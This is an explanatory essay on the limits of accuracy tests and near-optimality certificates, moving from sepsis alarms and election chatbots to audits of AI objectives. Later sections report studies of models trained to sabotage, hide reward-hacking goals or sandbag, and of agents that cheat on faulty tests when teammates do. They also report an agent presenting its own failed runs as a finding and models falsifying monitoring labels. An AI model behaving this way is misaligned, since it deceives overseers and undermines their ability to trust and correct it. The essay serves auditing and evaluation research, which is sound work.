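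The model's performance also depends on the patients. A later study used more than 800,000 patient encounters to find out why it varies between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't rely on a result from another hospital, even if both agree on the labels.

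Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The company changed the definition of sepsis onset and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results don't apply to the new version, and a hospital that follows this advice has to test the resulting model itself.

If loss is defined as usual, as the share of wrong answers, a certificate of near-optimality could have made matters worse. In the Michigan figures, the alarm is right for about 80 percent of hospitalizations, but a rule that never raises an alarm is right for 93 percent. If the best available network had a loss of 6.5 percent, that rule, with a loss of 7 percent, would pass as near-optimal to within half a percentage point even though it never finds a case of sepsis.

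A certificate would be more useful if its loss penalized a missed case much more than a false alarm. The hospital already knows from the accuracy test that the alarm performs poorly. It doesn't know whether a better model could do more with the same records, or whether the records contain too few early signs for any model to do well. In the first case the hospital would have reason to look for another supplier, and in the second to collect different data.

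### Seven chatbots and the version under test

Suppliers of chatbots that answer questions about voting tend to describe safeguards instead of promising an accuracy figure. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections. The models searched the web in 92 and 95 percent of cases, and the company concluded that users consistently get up-to-date information. But this test measured how often the models searched, and a model can search and still give the wrong deadline.

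The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of chatbots' answers to election questions. Its researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven chatbots, covering 63 close races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

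On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7 percent wrong or outdated answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

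The precision of these rates depends on the size of the October sample, which Gardner doesn't state, not on the 151,872 answers collected overall. If the sample had 1,000 voting answers spread evenly over the chatbots, Claude's rate would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. A sample of that size could distinguish Claude's rate from ChatGPT's but not from Copilot's.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface, McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. If so, the objection doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate. Separate error rates for the two interfaces, from the same questions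 on the same day, would show whether this is right, but Gardner's announcement gives only combined figures.

ChatGPT also changed during the test. On October 20, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles them with election officials. An average over October may therefore combine results from two different systems and describe neither accurately. Users of an online service depend on the supplier to tell them about such changes.

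What counts as an error can also change the result. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The October figure counts wrong facts but not omissions, so comparing the two doesn't show that the chatbots improved.

An overall accuracy figure would hardly reveal frequent errors about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51 percent of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting. If Claude gave a wrong answer in a third of them, its overall error rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

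Counting a chatbot's errors on registration deadlines is enough for voters, who don't need a certificate of near-optimality. Election offices publish the deadlines, so a system that looks them up correctly can come close to zero errors. What matters to voters is whether better answers were available, and the more accurate chatbots show that they were.

### Two leading models and the choice of task

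Buyers often have to rely on benchmark scores to estimate a model's accuracy on their own work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

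Epoch had used the same method in October on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Work that met 65 percent of the requirements scored 65 percent, and Epoch would still have rejected it or sent it back. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

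An average over so few tasks is imprecise. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across them, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. An average gap of 17 points would then be fairly strong evidence of a real difference on work of this kind, but the size of that difference would remain uncertain.

The ranking can reverse on other tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they consider it weak at software engineering. The index's overall scores also hide such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra led Claude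 Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The set of tasks also changes over time. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing easy tasks keeps the test difficult but makes its average harder to interpret. If a model scores 65 percent on 11 tasks and 100 percent on a twelfth, dropping the twelfth lowers its average by about 3 points, although the model hasn't changed.

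A buyer can't specify near-optimality for such work without choosing a distribution of tasks and a way to score them, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Epoch used a more practical benchmark, the work of a competent employee. An employer cares less about whether a model is the best of its size than about whether someone still has to check and correct its work. The models were also poor judges of their own work, rating it above better work by people.

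### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive accuracy claims, as it did against Workado. Its order requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but it shows what the agency expects of suppliers that advertise an accuracy figure. A supplier can avoid this expectation by not advertising a figure.

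The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and suppliers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Other articles require test data representative enough for the intended purpose and a description of known circumstances that could affect accuracy. Such a description could have warned a hospital with many cancer patients about the sepsis model.

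These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A sepsis alarm would probably come under the later date. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer voting questions probably isn't high-risk, so its supplier wouldn't have to declare how often those answers are right.

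Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. Article 8 is the closest the Act comes to requiring near-optimality. Under it, suppliers must meet the requirements in light of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This compares a system with what others have achieved, but doesn't require a lower bound on the loss of every network with the same architecture.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the newest voluntary American safety commitments, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. None of these terms requires a company to declare a model's accuracy or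 show that it is near-optimal.

Auditors with access to a company's records could still help with the problem that arose in the chatbot test. They could confirm which model version and safeguards were running on a given day, and whether outside testers had used the same ones as the public.

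## What certified accuracy leaves open about a model's objectives

An auditor can confirm how accurate a model is without learning what goals it tends to pursue. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of one of Anthropic's language models. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two harmless. The five models did not differ significantly on standard tests of ability, so nobody could have picked out the saboteurs by their scores.

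An Anthropic researcher who didn't know which models were which then audited all five. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher read some of those it rated most worrying. Within two hours the researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs. The agent alone identified only one of them. It recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these barely changed the averages over thousands of conversations, partly because the harmless models also behaved erratically at times. An accuracy figure is also an average, so rare misconduct can leave it almost unchanged.

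Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. Models that conceal their behaviour are harder to audit.

### Audits of models that conceal something

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

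Human auditors can attempt such a task only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when the findings of many runs were pooled. Success depended heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which a buyer who can only chat with a model doesn't have. Anthropic had also used this task while developing the agent, so the success rates may not be typical.

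AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI investigator examines a model, makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

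Chatting with the models easily revealed behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, but it rarely exposed the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chatting by more than about two percentage points.

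Some hidden behaviours affect the accuracy figure itself. A model "sandbags" if it performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners looked for sandbagging in five models. The team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. It also wrongly accused harmless models of sandbagging. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a public benchmark from 2025, covers models that withhold facts they know, such as a secret word or the user's gender.

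### Three gaps in the arithmetic

A model that passes every test can still fail many times in use. If it makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its error rate, at 95 percent confidence. If people use the model a million times a day, that bound still allows up to 1,000 failures a day, and all of them could be the same kind, such as a wrong dose for the same drug.

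Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and always fails on one kind, which makes up one in 10,000 requests. It fails 100 times a day, but a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests has a 74 percent chance of including none of that kind. To be confident that the model fails no more than about three times a day, the buyer would need a million trials without an error.

The second gap opens when the inputs change. Let D be the distribution on which the buyer tested the model h, and U the distribution on which people use it. As with inputs from a public generator, the loss can rise by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. This difference is called the total variation distance, TV(D, U), so

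L_U(h) ≤ L_D(h) + TV(D, U),

where L_D and L_U are the losses on the two distributions. In the earlier example, where a new scanner supplied 10 percent of a hospital's scans, the distance was 0.1. The bound allowed the loss to rise from 20 to 30 percent, and it actually rose to 28 percent.

Without further assumptions, nobody can improve on this bound, because the model's errors may fall exactly where U gives more probability than D. If the inputs in use never occurred in the tests, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any loss. This can happen after a harmless change. A new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter might never produce an image identical to one from the old scanner. The model may be equally accurate on both scanners' images, but the test result alone can't show whether it is.

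The third gap is that two models with the same score can behave differently. If each has a loss of 1 percent, they can disagree on up to 2 percent of the tested inputs, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. They can also disagree on every input outside the tested distribution.

A certificate of near-optimality would close none of these gaps. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, it would allow a model used a million times a day to produce 10,000 more failures each day than the best network in its class, and the best network may have rare failures of its own. The certificate compares losses only on D, so its guarantee doesn't extend to inputs from a different distribution. It also doesn't single out one model, because two networks that make no errors on D are both optimal and agree on every input D can produce, but may give different answers on other inputs.

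The soundness condition of PAC verification only prevents a verifier from accepting a model whose loss is too high. A supplier can therefore plant an unwanted behaviour outside the tested distribution and still deliver a near-optimal network while following the protocol honestly.

### Fifty networks with the same score

A training method is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how far such models can differ. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed.

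All 50 networks classified about 75.9 percent of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Two networks with that accuracy could disagree on at most 48 percent of the photographs, and pairs disagreed on 16 percent on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs disagreed on 51 percent. Part of the increase came from the choice of objects, since pairs disagreed on about 25 percent of the ImageNet photographs that show kinds of objects also found in ObjectNet.

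Average accuracy on ObjectNet was about 26 percent and varied little from network to network, so a buyer who compared only the averages would have thought the networks nearly interchangeable on these photographs too. The networks differed more on coarsely pixelated photographs, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times that on the ordinary test. A network's score on the ordinary test didn't reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

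Larger networks with more training data disagreed less often, but the pattern persisted. D'Amour and colleagues also found it in ten networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Again, the networks differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

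A hospital that buys one of these ten networks gets the result of an arbitrary choice that the accuracy test couldn't detect. Their scores on the standard test differ only slightly, so if one network is near-optimal to within a tolerance larger than those differences, all ten are.

### An agent that runs past the coin

The networks in these experiments differ in how they classify unfamiliar inputs. A similar ambiguity can affect the goal of a model that acts. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

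When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

In the training levels, an agent that runs to the end collects every coin it can reach, and so does an agent that looks for the coin. Both could be optimal, and no certificate based on those levels could distinguish them. Even after the failure, the agent's goal was not obvious, because it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments, which favoured moving right.

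A second experiment had no such shortcut based on position. The agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not determined whether the colour or the shape was the goal, so its choice depended on the network and the training method.

Language models can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, although every training label was correct.

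A guarantee about an agent's worst case would protect against wrong goals better than one about its average. Near-optimality here means that an agent's average reward is close to the highest possible. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent collects in an environment and the most it could have collected there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a near-optimal agent may still pursue the wrong goal, but that this can't happen if the agent makes its largest regret over all environments as small as possible. In small simulated worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust than the standard method, but they did not always find the ideal agent. The guarantee also covers only the environments that the designer includes.

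### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit an agent's behaviour equally well, however much of it one observes. Behaviour alone is therefore often not enough to identify the reward an agent pursues.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the world, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. Over a whole run, the total changes by

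(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the other terms cancel. The agent can't change its starting state s₀, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount of reward, and the best behaviour doesn't change. This holds in every environment, so an auditor doesn't need to tell the two rewards apart.

Other differences can matter later. If a warehouse robot has never been able to leave the building, its behaviour gives no evidence of the reward it attaches to going outside. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that arbitrary changes to the reward for impossible steps don't affect behaviour. If someone later leaves a door open, two robots that had behaved identically may act differently.

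*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where two rewards can lead to identical outputs in training but very different ones after the inputs change. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures this ambiguity by inferring a range of plausible rewards from a language model's answers, with a probability for each. It uses the spread to show how uncertain the reward remains.

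A model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it. In theory, hidden behaviour can be infeasible to detect by testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that, under stated assumptions, a finite set of tests can only narrow a model down to a group of models that behave alike in those tests.

### Agents that cheat in company

A model can behave differently in a new setting even when nobody has planted a hidden behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, and they were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

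Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

We could not have predicted the 94 percent cheating rate in teams by running more trials with single agents, which would only have made the estimate of the 7 percent solo rate more precise. Because of the record, team agents received inputs that never occurred in the solo test. The total variation distance between the two input distributions was therefore 1, and the bound allowed any rate of cheating in teams.

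The team instructions contributed to the cheating, as did the presence of other agents. The instructions contained a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Other agents can also learn a working method from a cheat in the record, which may be why rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

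Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. No agent in these networks cheated on a second problem, so the result also depends on the task.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A buyer who ranked the models by the visible tests would have missed this difference, or even preferred the wrong model, because cheating agents passed a test that honest agents failed.

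These rates may not apply to ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat arises among agents in commercial use is unknown. But the study shows that even a precise measurement of how an agent behaves alone can poorly predict how it behaves in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of others.

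### What accuracy does show

An accuracy test establishes that the model is competent on the tested distribution. This rules out a common cause of harm, since many failures come from models that can't do the job, as happened with the sepsis alarm and the detector of AI-written text.

The test also bounds how often the model misbehaves on that distribution, provided the scoring counts the misbehavior as an error. If sabotage always produces a wrong answer, a model with a loss of 1 percent sabotages at most 1 percent of the tested tasks. The bound doesn't cover misbehavior that leaves the answer correct, such as flattering the user. In Vaid's experiments, the visible tests scored cheating as success.

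A high score also gives grounds to reject some objectives. Suppose 2 percent of the levels in the video game have the coin off the path to the end. An agent that only runs to the right collects 98 percent of the coins. If the buyer's test shows that an agent collects at least 99.5 percent, the agent can't be ignoring the coin. Such levels also help in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

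This argument is weaker on a hard task without a certificate of near-optimality. When the million-dollar model errs on 20 percent of scans, the buyer can't tell whether an unwanted objective causes 2 of those 20 percentage points. A certificate with a tolerance of 1 point would rule this out if another network in the class could avoid the errors that objective causes without making new ones. Even then, the buyer would have excluded only objectives that lower accuracy on the tested scans. No accuracy test on that distribution can detect an objective that leads to the same answers as the intended one.

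### Testing conduct and testing more widely

A buyer can learn more by choosing test inputs on purpose. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test compares performance across groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

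Contrastive tests work well for hidden behaviour that depends on the user. A buyer could submit the same 500 draft articles twice, once under the name of an Anthropic researcher and once under the name of someone at another company. By comparing the responses, the buyer could detect a model that praises only Anthropic's staff, without having to judge the drafts' quality. But the buyer has to think of the relevant feature first. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and 3,000 trials can cover at most 0.3 percent of them.

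Deliberate sampling also gives much tighter limits on rare failures. The kind of request discussed earlier makes up 100 of a million daily uses. If the buyer runs 3,000 trials on requests of this kind alone and finds no errors, the failure rate among them is at most 0.1 percent, or about one failure every ten days. With 3,000 trials chosen at random from all uses, the buyer could easily see no errors even if the model failed on all 100 of these requests every day.

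A buyer who doesn't know how often each situation will arise can give them equal weight in the test. If there are ten situations, the average loss under any mix of them can't exceed the loss in the worst one, which is at most ten times the test average. A tested limit of 0.1 percent therefore guarantees a loss of at most 1 percent for any mix. This bound is useful where the total variation bound is not, but it doesn't cover situations left out of the test.

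Testing a model's conduct requires scenarios in which it could behave badly and a way to recognize when it does. Such tests have exposed problems in models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, four case studies in which leading models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code, assisting fraud or falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Such cases show that a behaviour can occur, but estimating how often it occurs in ordinary use requires a sample from ordinary use.

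A newer method tests for a tendency without finding the situation that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

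The first test used five models with hidden behaviours and five similar models without them. Ten standard prompting techniques could not tell the two groups apart, but training 5 percent of the weights could for all five behaviours. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes pretends to have run code. The study's ordinary test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, and other researchers had needed a large search to find prompts that triggered it. After training on 5 percent of the adjustable weights, the model showed the behaviour at 64 percent of the level it reached when all of them were trained. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

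The auditor has to train a share of the weights small enough that not every model can learn the behaviour, but large enough that the model can learn something. The auditor also needs access to train the model, and other models or behaviours to compare it with. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor does not have to guess the situation in which a behaviour appears, but still has to suspect the behaviour, or something close to it, to write the examples.
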